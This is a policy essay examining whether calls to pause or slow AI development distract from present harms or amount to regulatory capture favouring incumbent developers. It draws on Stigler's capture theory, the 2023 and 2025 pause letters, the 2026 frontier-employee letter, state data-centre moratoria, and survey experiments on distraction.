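# Do calls to pause AI development shift regulatory attention and favour incumbent developers?

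## What are the two charges against pause calls, and what would show them true?

A pause, or moratorium, on artificial intelligence (AI) development is a halt to training or releasing AI systems above some level of capability, either for a set time or until developers meet some condition. Pacing is a milder measure in which developers keep building frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, but deliberately more slowly. Researchers and campaigners have called for one or the other since 2023, mostly because of existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. In 2026 people inside the industry joined them. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. In September the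 heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, also publicly supported slowing down.

Critics make two charges against calls for a pause. The first is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as discrimination, fraud, misinformation, job loss and violations of privacy. The second is that calls for a pause lead to rules that shield established developers from competition. David Sacks, who chairs the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, made the second charge in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes. Sacks wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI should simply slow down, and that if they did not, "we’ll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". A month later, the blogger Scott Alexander addressed both charges in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), along with the suspicion that companies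 talk about danger to hype their products, and concluded that "all of these stories are clearly false".

The two charges are often made together, but either could be true without the other. Warnings of extinction might crowd fraud and discrimination out of the news without leading to any law, in which case no developer would gain a protected market. Or a legislature might pass a licensing rule that drives out small developers while its other committees continue their work on privacy and fraud as before.

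### Attention, and whose

The distraction argument is a claim about agenda-setting, meaning influence over which issues people treat as important, as distinct from what they decide about them. A warning can affect the public, the press or officials. Surveys can show whether people who have just read about extinction care less about biased hiring software. Counts of articles can show whether newspapers drop one subject when they take up another. Bills, hearings, budgets and enforcement cases can show whether officials' priorities have changed. A shift in one group's attention may not change another's, since a regulator working under an existing statute may keep the same caseload whatever the news covers.

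Critics do not always say which of these they mean. In October 2026, the science writer Philip Ball complained in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* mainly that journalists had hardly questioned the warnings of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic. Ball also argued that society has let the AI industry "set the terms of debate" for years. Andrew Ng, who helped launch the research group Google Brain, thinks extinction scenarios could distract from practical safety engineering such as better testing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*. Ng's worry is about the attention of engineers and their employers, and an opinion poll could not settle whether it is justified.

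Research on industry influence also discusses agenda-setting, which is one reason people treat the two charges as one. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts from academia, government and civil society about how the industry shapes US policy. Agenda-setting was the most common answer, named by 15 experts, while 13 named direct advocacy. But the experts described companies spreading arguments against regulation, as well as steering officials towards some problems and away from others. The outcomes they feared most were no AI regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favours certain goals over others. Only the last comes close to the distraction argument, and the interviews predate the companies' own calls to slow down.

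### What counts as regulatory capture

Regulatory capture, broadly, is the steering of regulation by an industry towards its own benefit and away from the public's. The usual starting point is a 1971 article. The Chicago economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that regulation is, as a rule, something an industry acquires, "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". (The phrase "regulatory capture" appears nowhere in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out.)

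Stigler argued that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry, because keeping newcomers out protects its gains. In his example, the American oil industry obtained import quotas rather than cash because existing refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer. The quotas added $5 billion or more a year to the country's petroleum bill. He also cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Critics of a pause expect a licence or a compulsory waiting period to have a similar effect.

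But Stigler did not think the biggest firms always come out ahead. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, and under the oil quotas the smallest refineries got quotas worth 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest got 3.8 percent. Later scholars have not fully accepted his thesis. A critique in the online magazine ProMarket lists the words "as a rule" as the first of his article's weaknesses, calling them a plain overclaim.

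In an older and narrower sense, capture means that an industry gradually wins over an existing agency that legislators created to restrain it. The usual evidence is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the act behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would come round to the railroads' view. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that the letter shows only what one interested observer predicted. People who call for a pause want a rule that does not yet exist, so the advantage charge mostly concerns capture in Stigler's sense. Agency capture becomes relevant once somebody has to check compliance, and Sacks already raises it by calling METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, "intertwined" with Anthropic's investors and staff.

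Carpenter and Moss set a much harder test than either tradition. Anyone alleging capture should

- offer a model of the public interest that is definite enough for others to show it wrong;
- show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry intended the shift and acted for it, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

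Neither profit nor motive alone meets this test. An industry can profit from a rule by coincidence, or as a by-product of a rule that serves the public. Carpenter and Moss accept that a test this strict may miss some real capture, but they think it is far more common to find capture where there is none. They consider the old regulation of American air travel probably the closest thing to a proven case, but judge that even there, proof is lacking that the airlines' own efforts caused the policy.

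The first requirement is hard for anyone in the pause debate to settle. Engstrom (2013) stresses that a claim of capture always rests on a difficult counterfactual, because it assumes some idea of what the public interest required. In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests inferring the public interest from the statutes Congress has passed. Congress has passed no statute on pausing AI, so anyone alleging capture has to argue about the danger itself. If unchecked development threatens human survival, a rule that stops it does not depart from the public interest, whoever makes money from it. The advantage charge is easier to prove than capture because it requires only that the rule shelter incumbents.

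Firms can also use capture to get rules weakened or left unenforced, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. They think most of the plausible cases of capture in recent decades are of this kind. A company that lobbies against a pause is therefore open to the same accusation as one that lobbies for it. Wei and colleagues note that commentators on AI mostly have only Stigler's version in mind, and they doubt the sincerity of some companies that make the accusation and benefit from it. A contributor to Democracy Journal observes that claims of capture can end an argument without supplying evidence on the disputed question, because they make it look improper to take one side seriously.

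### Motive, effect and merit

Intent is hard to establish when people want the same rule for different reasons. The economist Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, named this situation in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists lobby for laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they object to drink. Bootleggers support the same laws because their legal competitors have to shut. Both groups gain, and regulators are content because the law is easy to administer. In a 1999 retrospective published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Yandle wrote that Baptists supply the public moral case, while the much less visible bootleggers expect to profit from the restriction. The two groups don't need to conspire, or even talk to each other.

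Yandle's account fits AI imperfectly. His bootleggers keep out of sight, whereas Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing down in a public essay. One person may also be both Baptist and bootlegger. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, quotes the technology investor Gavin Baker, who thought that Amodei was surely sincere and that the proposals would also be good for his business in the long term.

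Baker distinguished motive, or why somebody backs a rule, from effect, or what the rule does to competition. Much of the debate conflates the two. Merit, or whether the public is better off with the rule, is a separate question. Sincere people can write a rule that only large firms can afford to obey, and a rule that favours large firms can still be worth having. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises an example from the economist Sam Peltzman, the requirement that drug makers prove new medicines safe and effective. This requirement may do good on balance, but established companies bear its costs far more easily than small innovators do.

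A proposal made out of self-interest can still be good policy, and Sacks comes close to conceding this. He suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI want to slow down partly because they fear lawsuits over cyberattacks, but he supports their slowing down if their unreleased models are frightening enough. He objects to what he takes to be their conditions, which include suspending antitrust law and giving evaluators power over competitors.

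Much of each side's evidence bears on a different question from the one in dispute. Alexander points out that Amodei was discussing the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half of whom saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. This is strong evidence that executives did not invent the danger to win a regulation, but it doesn't show what a pause law would do to a start-up. Sacks infers motive from conduct, arguing that companies that mean what they say will slow down unprompted. But a sincere company in a race might keep going for fear that its rivals would not slow down, and *Pacing the Frontier* describes this pressure. A failure to slow down is therefore consistent with both sincerity and insincerity. Whether advanced AI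 could escape human control depends on the technology, not on a chief executive's motives or a company's market share.

### Who the incumbents are

An incumbent is an established developer with a large share of the market, but people who make the advantage charge name different firms. Sacks means Anthropic and OpenAI, which he considers a duopoly at the frontier. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) applies Stigler's argument to AI legislation and expects "the Googles and Facebooks of the world" to shape the rules meant to constrain them. Chip makers such as Nvidia could also count as incumbents, since every large developer needs their chips.

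These firms want different things. Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, Facebook's parent, were among the first 25 signatories of a letter supporting open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. *Pacing the Frontier* appeared four days later. The heads of Nvidia and Meta have since spoken against a broad or coordinated slowdown. According to Olson, Google joined Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX in endorsing a possible pause.

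The verdict therefore depends on which firms count as incumbents. If they are Anthropic and OpenAI, a pause could preserve their lead, an incentive that Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have both pointed to. Meta is far larger than most start-ups, but a pause would leave it behind. The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* reproduces a September post in which Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote of what would happen "as we get closer to the frontier", which suggests Meta had not yet reached it. Chip makers would presumably sell less if their customers trained fewer models. If the incumbents are Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, the place to look for capture is among the opponents of a pause.

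Critics who name the same two laboratories disagree about how strong their position is. Sacks sees a duopoly, while the investor Steve Eisman told CNBC that the companies have no lasting protection from competitors and are manufacturing a crisis to get it. Truthout's contributor distrusts both camps and thinks pacing could make the few frontier companies indispensable to writing the rules that govern them.

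### The links in each chain

The distraction argument holds only if people hear the warning, change their priorities because of it, and present harms lose attention as a result. The first condition is the easiest to establish. The second is harder, because a warning may arrive in the same week as a hacking incident or a startling new model, either of which could change opinion on its own. Critics most often take the third for granted. The version that Alexander sets out to rebut assumes that attention is fixed, so every inch of newsprint on extinction leaves an inch less for plagiarism or water use. But total attention may grow. If coverage of AI doubles, present harms can get a smaller share of the articles and still get more articles than before, so critics and defenders can reach opposite conclusions depending on which they count.

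The advantage charge is true only if the call becomes a rule, the rule burdens rivals more than incumbents, and market shares shift as a result. The burden can fall unevenly if compliance costs about the same for a small firm as for a large one. It can also fall unevenly because of the threshold, which is the amount of computing power, revenue or capability above which the rule applies. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how a threshold can come to hurt smaller firms without anyone intending it. The frontier moves fast, so a threshold that only the leaders cross today will soon cover many more models, including those of smaller firms that may be unable to comply. A rule that continued to bind only the leaders would instead give rivals time to catch up.

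Market shares then have to move because of the rule, not because of chip prices or a better product elsewhere. Rivals would have to shrink, sell up or never start, and the ones that never start are the hardest to count. Showing all of this would prove the advantage charge. Proving capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard would also require showing that the incumbents worked for that result and that it left the public worse off.

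## What have pause proposals asked for, and whom would they bind?

The best-known call for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" immediately and for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 earlier in March. The letter asked for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange the pause quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit.

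There was no agreed measure of how powerful a model was, and Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify a pause. Six months was only a minimum. The signers also thought that powerful systems should be developed only once people were confident that their effects would be good, which could take much longer. But they said they did not want to halt AI development in general, only the race towards ever-larger models.

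More than 31,000 people have signed the letter. According to The Decoder, early signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Emad Mostaque, co-founder of the image-generation company Stability AI. The letter mentioned propaganda and job loss as well as loss of control. Its first footnote cited "Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the harms of language models, but the paper's authors then rejected the letter.

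No lab paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Musk was founding an AI company, xAI, at the time and announced it that July.

### The suspicion that signers wanted to catch up

Musk's conduct fed a suspicion that some signers wanted OpenAI to pause while they caught up. The letter's terms would have allowed this, because in March 2023 a halt on training models more powerful than GPT-4 would have stopped OpenAI's next model while letting developers with weaker models keep training until they reached GPT-4's level. Mostaque ran a competitor, and three other signers worked at DeepMind, a sister company of Google, which was trying to match OpenAI's products. The suspicion fits Musk best and fits academics such as Bengio and Russell poorly, since they had no models of their own to advance.

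If the 2023 signers were trying to stall OpenAI, as some critics suspect, that undermines the charge that a pause protects incumbents. A pause that let competitors catch up would have hurt OpenAI, so the same critics cannot also say it would have secured OpenAI's position. The two accusations are compatible only if "incumbent" means a large company that is not in the lead, such as Google at the time. Six months is very little time to build a competitor from nothing, so most of the gain would probably have gone to companies that already had chips and staff. OpenAI had an equally selfish reason to refuse the pause, which was to keep its lead.

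### A warning, then a prohibition

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, though none of them had signed the pause letter in March. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, also signed. The statement did not call for a pause, though people often remember it and the March letter as one campaign. It had no trigger or end date, and no developer would have had to change its plans. It was only an attempt to set the agenda, so the distraction argument can fairly be made against it, but the charge of protecting incumbents fits it poorly.

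The Future of Life Institute made a stronger demand on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The signers called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed, along with Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and five Nobel laureates. The institute's website later showed 134,015 signatures.

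Signers disagreed about what the statement asked for. Russell, quoted in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signer, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause proposed in 2023. The text supports both readings because it does not specify who would judge when scientists agree or the public consents. A poll the institute released with the statement suggested that the public was far from consenting. In it, 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the unregulated status quo.

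The prohibition would have stopped the leading companies from developing the superintelligence they were working towards, but it would have taken no product off the market, because no company had superintelligence in 2025. It made no exception for small developers and set no amount of computing power at which they would have to stop. A company might therefore learn that it had violated the prohibition only after training the model. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in Congress in September 2026, has to address this problem in legal language.

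### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, came from inside the companies and asked for much less. The signers wanted government help with tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They mainly feared recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human work. They thought society "may need the option to buy time", but did not say what should trigger a slowdown or when one should end.

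At publication the letter had 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. They included Amodei, Jakub Pachocki (OpenAI's chief scientist) and Shengjia Zhao (Meta's chief scientist). Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the text. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of the signers and said "they don’t want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Some signers went further in their own comments. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

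It is unclear how far the letter came from the staff themselves. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had helped to shape its language. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces an early count, based on LinkedIn headcounts, in which 546 people at Anthropic had signed, or 9.8 percent of its staff, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and DeepMind. xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was missing. The letter was therefore most popular at a company that critics of a pause say would be likely to benefit from one. But Anthropic has also long attracted people who worry about AI risk, so the count is consistent with either commercial interest or concern about risk.

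The letter drew several objections. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes the economist Christian Catalini, who asked why China would wait, and the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky, who wrote that the companies "could just stop". It also mentions the familiar suspicion of protectionism, which it calls "a charge, not a proven motive". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction, complained instead that the letter was "softpedaling" a danger that called for stopping the work at once.

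As written, the letter would not have stopped any developer. If governments built the tools and used them, the rule would apply to companies close to automating AI research, but the signers left others to decide which companies those are.

### Pausing the buildings

Campaigns against data centres, the buildings where developers train and run their models, seek a different kind of pause. Their supporters mostly object to higher electricity bills, water use and secretive deals, and only some mention advanced AI as such. The AI Now Institute, a research group known for its work on present harms and corporate power, recommends a temporary national halt in *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*. The criticism that pauses distract from present harms does not fit this proposal.

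In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop the construction of large data centres nationwide, and upgrades to existing ones, until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. It has not become law. States have moved faster:

- **New York.** In June the legislature passed a one-year moratorium on permits for data centres expected to draw more than 20 megawatts. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it, and in July announced a pause of up to a year on large facilities, the country's first statewide one according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). In early December a bill with stringent rules was on its way to Hochul's desk, as Dalban (2026) reports in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*.
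- **Texas.** The grid operator stopped approving large new connections in August and the environmental regulator stopped issuing permits in September. The regulator resumed on 17 November, while the grid operator's pause continued. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a new moratorium from 19 January until the legislature passes protections.
- **New Mexico.** Governor-elect Deb Haaland has promised a pause on day one, and legislators are drafting a moratorium that could last 18 months, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026).

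Voters are behind much of the push to pause data centres. *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (The National, 2026) reports that they considered at least 41 local data-centre measures in November and approved nearly every moratorium among them. Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*, counts nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause. These states have 158.6 gigawatts of planned capacity, 41 percent of the national total. Another 56.7 gigawatts already under construction across the country are less exposed to a pause.

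### Do building freezes favour whoever has already built?

Depp (2026), in *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button*, argues that a moratorium favours incumbents because it protects existing data centres from new ones, makes scarce computing capacity more valuable, and suits companies large enough to wait, lobby, sue or build elsewhere. He warns that a restraint on large technology companies may become "Big Tech’s best moat". Depp writes from a firmly free-market position, and he reasons from theory and does not measure the effects of any moratorium.

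Financial analysts, who have no obvious stake in that argument, expect something similar. In Reuters' *Factbox-Companies most exposed to potential US data-center curbs after blue sweep* (2026), analysts at J.P. Morgan say tougher approval would give already approved projects "a significant advantage". Others think a slowdown could raise the value of capacity that Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent, already own or lease. Oracle and CoreWeave, which rent out computing power and are still building, are among the companies at risk. On the day after the election, shares in Amazon, Alphabet and Meta rose and CoreWeave's fell by more than 5 percent, according to *Democratic victories put billions in AI data center projects at risk*. The price moves fit the theory but are weak evidence, because investors had been selling technology shares for weeks and the same election changed control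 of Congress.

The effect of these pauses looks small so far. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) forecasts 121 gigawatts of new US capacity in 2027–2030. The firm estimates that a renewed Texas permit pause lasting until September 2027 would delay about 3 gigawatts, and that pauses sustained for another year would delay more than 10. Most of the delayed capacity would be running by the end of 2030. Rystad expects a more lasting effect from the price of reserving power. Virginia will require 14-year commitments and collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, so a 100-megawatt project could have to put up $150 million. Depp recommends collateral and minimum payments instead of a moratorium. They may well be fairer to other electricity customers, but a small developer could find them harder to survive than a year's wait.

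A freeze would also benefit different companies from the ones Sacks had in mind. OpenAI and Anthropic lead in models but need far more computing power than they have, so a freeze would make both more dependent on the cloud companies, some of which compete with them. Hindustan Times' *The Election Day Revolt That Threatens America’s AI Boom* reports that senior leaders at OpenAI discussed after the election whether to lower expectations for next year's capacity, and that Anthropic had already warned investors that moratoriums could delay or prevent facilities it needs.

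### Sorting the calls by whom they bind

**Only the leader.** In practice this was the 2023 letter, although its authors addressed it to every lab. It would not have stayed that way for long. By 2026 a line fixed at GPT-4 would have caught every serious developer, including publishers of open-weight models, which is the drift that Dean Ball describes in his work on thresholds. (Ball had joined OpenAI by July 2026, and signed *Pacing the Frontier*.)

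A slowdown built with the tools that *Pacing the Frontier* requests would bind every company above a set threshold. Companies below it could catch up with the leaders but not overtake them while the rule held. Whether that would benefit the leaders depends on how far behind the others are and how long the rule lasts.

The superintelligence prohibition would bind every developer regardless of size, but it would affect them at different times. The leaders would have to abandon their next goal, while a company years behind the frontier would give up nothing for years. The leaders could still sell their existing models, and if nobody could build a much better one, companies would probably compete more on price and distribution, where large firms are strong.

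Data-centre moratoria fit none of these groups well. They apply to anyone who wants to build a data centre, regardless of its purpose or how capable its models are, and they let finished sites keep running. The 2023 letter would have held back the leading company, whereas a moratorium mostly holds back those who still need to build. In 2026, that includes the two companies with the leading models.

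## Do warnings of extinction make the public care less about present harms?

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", rejected the 2023 pause letter in a statement of 31 March on the website of DAIR (2023), Gebru's research institute. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to help people tell synthetic media from real, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. In their view the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already causing, including the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They called it dangerous "to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse".

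They also argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" encourages people to see a sentient being behind a chatbot's text, when the companies that build and deploy the chatbot are responsible for it. They wanted rules that make those companies document their training data and be accountable for what their products produce. Someone who reads warnings of extinction might therefore worry as much as ever about faked images, but blame runaway software for them instead of the companies. A survey that measures only how worried people are would not detect this change in blame.

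The distraction argument is older than the letter. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had suggested that stories about superintelligence could draw people away from more urgent problems. The argument spread quickly after the letter. In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI posed risks today, and *Big bang, low bar* is partly a reply to that editorial. In *Scientific American*, Alex Hanna and Bender argued for concentrating on real harms and complained that too much AI research comes from company laboratories or from academics with industry money.

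### The premises

Applied to the public, the argument is that people have limited attention for the dangers of AI, that warnings of extinction take up some of it, and that present harms get less as a result.

The most careful examination of the argument is *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025). Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. They set the argument out differently, as a claim that talk of extinction has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies frame the public debate around the future, and leads politicians to write bills about systems that do not exist yet. For each effect, they ask whether it is real, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract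 anyone from present harms. Most of their analysis also applies to the simpler version of the argument.

They deny that attention is always limited in the way the argument needs. A rule against a present harm may also reduce the chance of a catastrophe, and a growing industry could spend more on both problems. But they accept some trade-offs. Cleaning biased and toxic material out of training data might be a priority for someone worried about discrimination but seem useless to someone worried about losing control of AI. The premise seems most plausible for things people can count and use up, such as a regulator's staff hours or a foundation's grants, and it is less obvious that a citizen has a fixed amount of concern.

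Swoboda and colleagues question the premise that warnings of extinction take up attention, mostly by arguing that the evidence for it has other causes. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm. They also argue that technology executives probably owe their prominence to their money rather than to talk of extinction, since tobacco and energy companies also dominated policy discussions of their products, usually while playing the dangers down.

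It is also unclear how much public attention the early warnings received. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety's statement and the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots. Search data don't capture what people saw in the headlines, but they suggest that there was little public attention for the warnings to divert in those years.

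Swoboda and colleagues are less convincing on whether companies use talk of future risks to distract from present harms. They mention that Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline, and that whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from reporting safety risks. Both examples are weak evidence, since a company can apologise for a faulty product, or silence its employees, and still prefer to talk about distant dangers. Their argument from self-interest is better, because frightening people about AI is a risky way to avoid regulation when it will probably make them want more of it now.

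The distraction argument can also suit companies that want to avoid limits on their future models. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of speculative predictions.

Swoboda and colleagues judge the argument "largely unsupported", but accept that warnings could cause some distraction. They base part of their case on new laws and on indicators that Erich Grunewald gathered in 2023, but this evidence concerns officials and institutions more than public opinion.

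### Does worry run out?

The idea behind the first premise is known in psychology as the "finite pool of worry". Elke Weber proposed in a 2006 article on climate change that as people become more afraid of one danger, they become less afraid of others. Weber drew on a small study of farmers in Argentina, who worried less about one kind of risk when they grew more worried about another, although the first risk had not changed.

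The COVID-19 pandemic was a much larger test of the idea, which did poorly. Evensen and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same British people in 2019 and again in June 2020, and found that the pandemic had hardly changed their views on climate change. Sisco and colleagues (2023), a team that included Weber, separated worry from attention. Attention to climate change fell as attention shifted to the virus, but people who worried more about the virus tended to worry more about the climate as well. Warnings of extinction from AI could therefore reduce news coverage of present harms even if they don't make people worry less about those harms.

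The rival hypothesis is that worries about AI reinforce each other. There is more reason to expect this of worries about AI than of worries about a virus and the climate, because extinction and biased hiring software involve the same technology and often the same companies. Someone who reads that AI companies cannot control their systems may well also trust those systems less to screen job applications.

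### The Zurich experiments

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the argument directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February, had 3,000 American respondents. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

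Hoes and Gilardi divided the respondents into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second read five about AI's immediate dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone or political slant would not affect the answers.

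Respondents then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, they rated how likely AI was to cause each problem or be capable of causing it, a measure Hoes and Gilardi call capability. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed two things, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. Study 3 included all three questions.

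The table shows the effects of reading the extinction headlines. The adjusted P value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines did nothing, corrected for the many hypotheses the study tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What respondents rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
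| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

People who read the warnings thought AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the seven estimated effects on concern about immediate risks are also positive, but only one is clearly distinguishable from zero. This is weak evidence that the two worries reinforce each other. If the warnings distracted people from present harms, the estimates should be negative.

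The one decrease was in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It could mean that people still expect bias and misinformation but consider them less serious in comparison with extinction. Study 3 repeated the question with more people and found a small rise. It also had each respondent rate every statement, whereas in Study 2 each person rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, and half the respondents were British. Study 3 is probably the better guide, and its published figures make a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely for either likelihood or impact. Still, the two studies gave different answers, so a third would be useful.

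The paper's title therefore slightly overstates its results. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi report no "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction. Hoes says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, which roughly matches the results.

Hoes and Gilardi also found that people in every group thought immediate risks were more likely than existential ones, and thought AI was more capable of causing them. But they rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about equally. That is odd if they took the question literally, since human extinction would presumably have a larger impact than misinformation. Some may have given extinction a lower impact rating because they found it far-fetched. The impact scale looks like the least trustworthy of the three,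 and it produced the result that most favours the distraction argument.

### What the experiments could not test

Reading five headlines takes a few minutes, so the experiments cannot show how people respond to a campaign that lasts for months or to hearing about extinction every day for a year.

A more serious problem with the comparison is that the extinction group read something extra while the control group read nothing, so nobody missed a story about discrimination because one about extinction had replaced it. That can happen in a newspaper, and a reader who never sees a story about biased software is less likely to worry about it. The experiments show that one worry does not displace another in readers' minds, but they do not test whether editors drop one subject for the other.

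The published test of distraction also uses only respondents' ratings of capability, likelihood and impact. Hoes and Gilardi asked some respondents to sign a petition for responsible AI development and asked others about AI policies, but the test doesn't use those responses. Someone who rates job loss as highly as before might still give their one donation to a campaign against superintelligence, or write their one letter to a member of Congress in support of it. The respondents came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for money. Hoes and Gilardi balanced the samples for ideology and gender, but did not draw them at random from the population.

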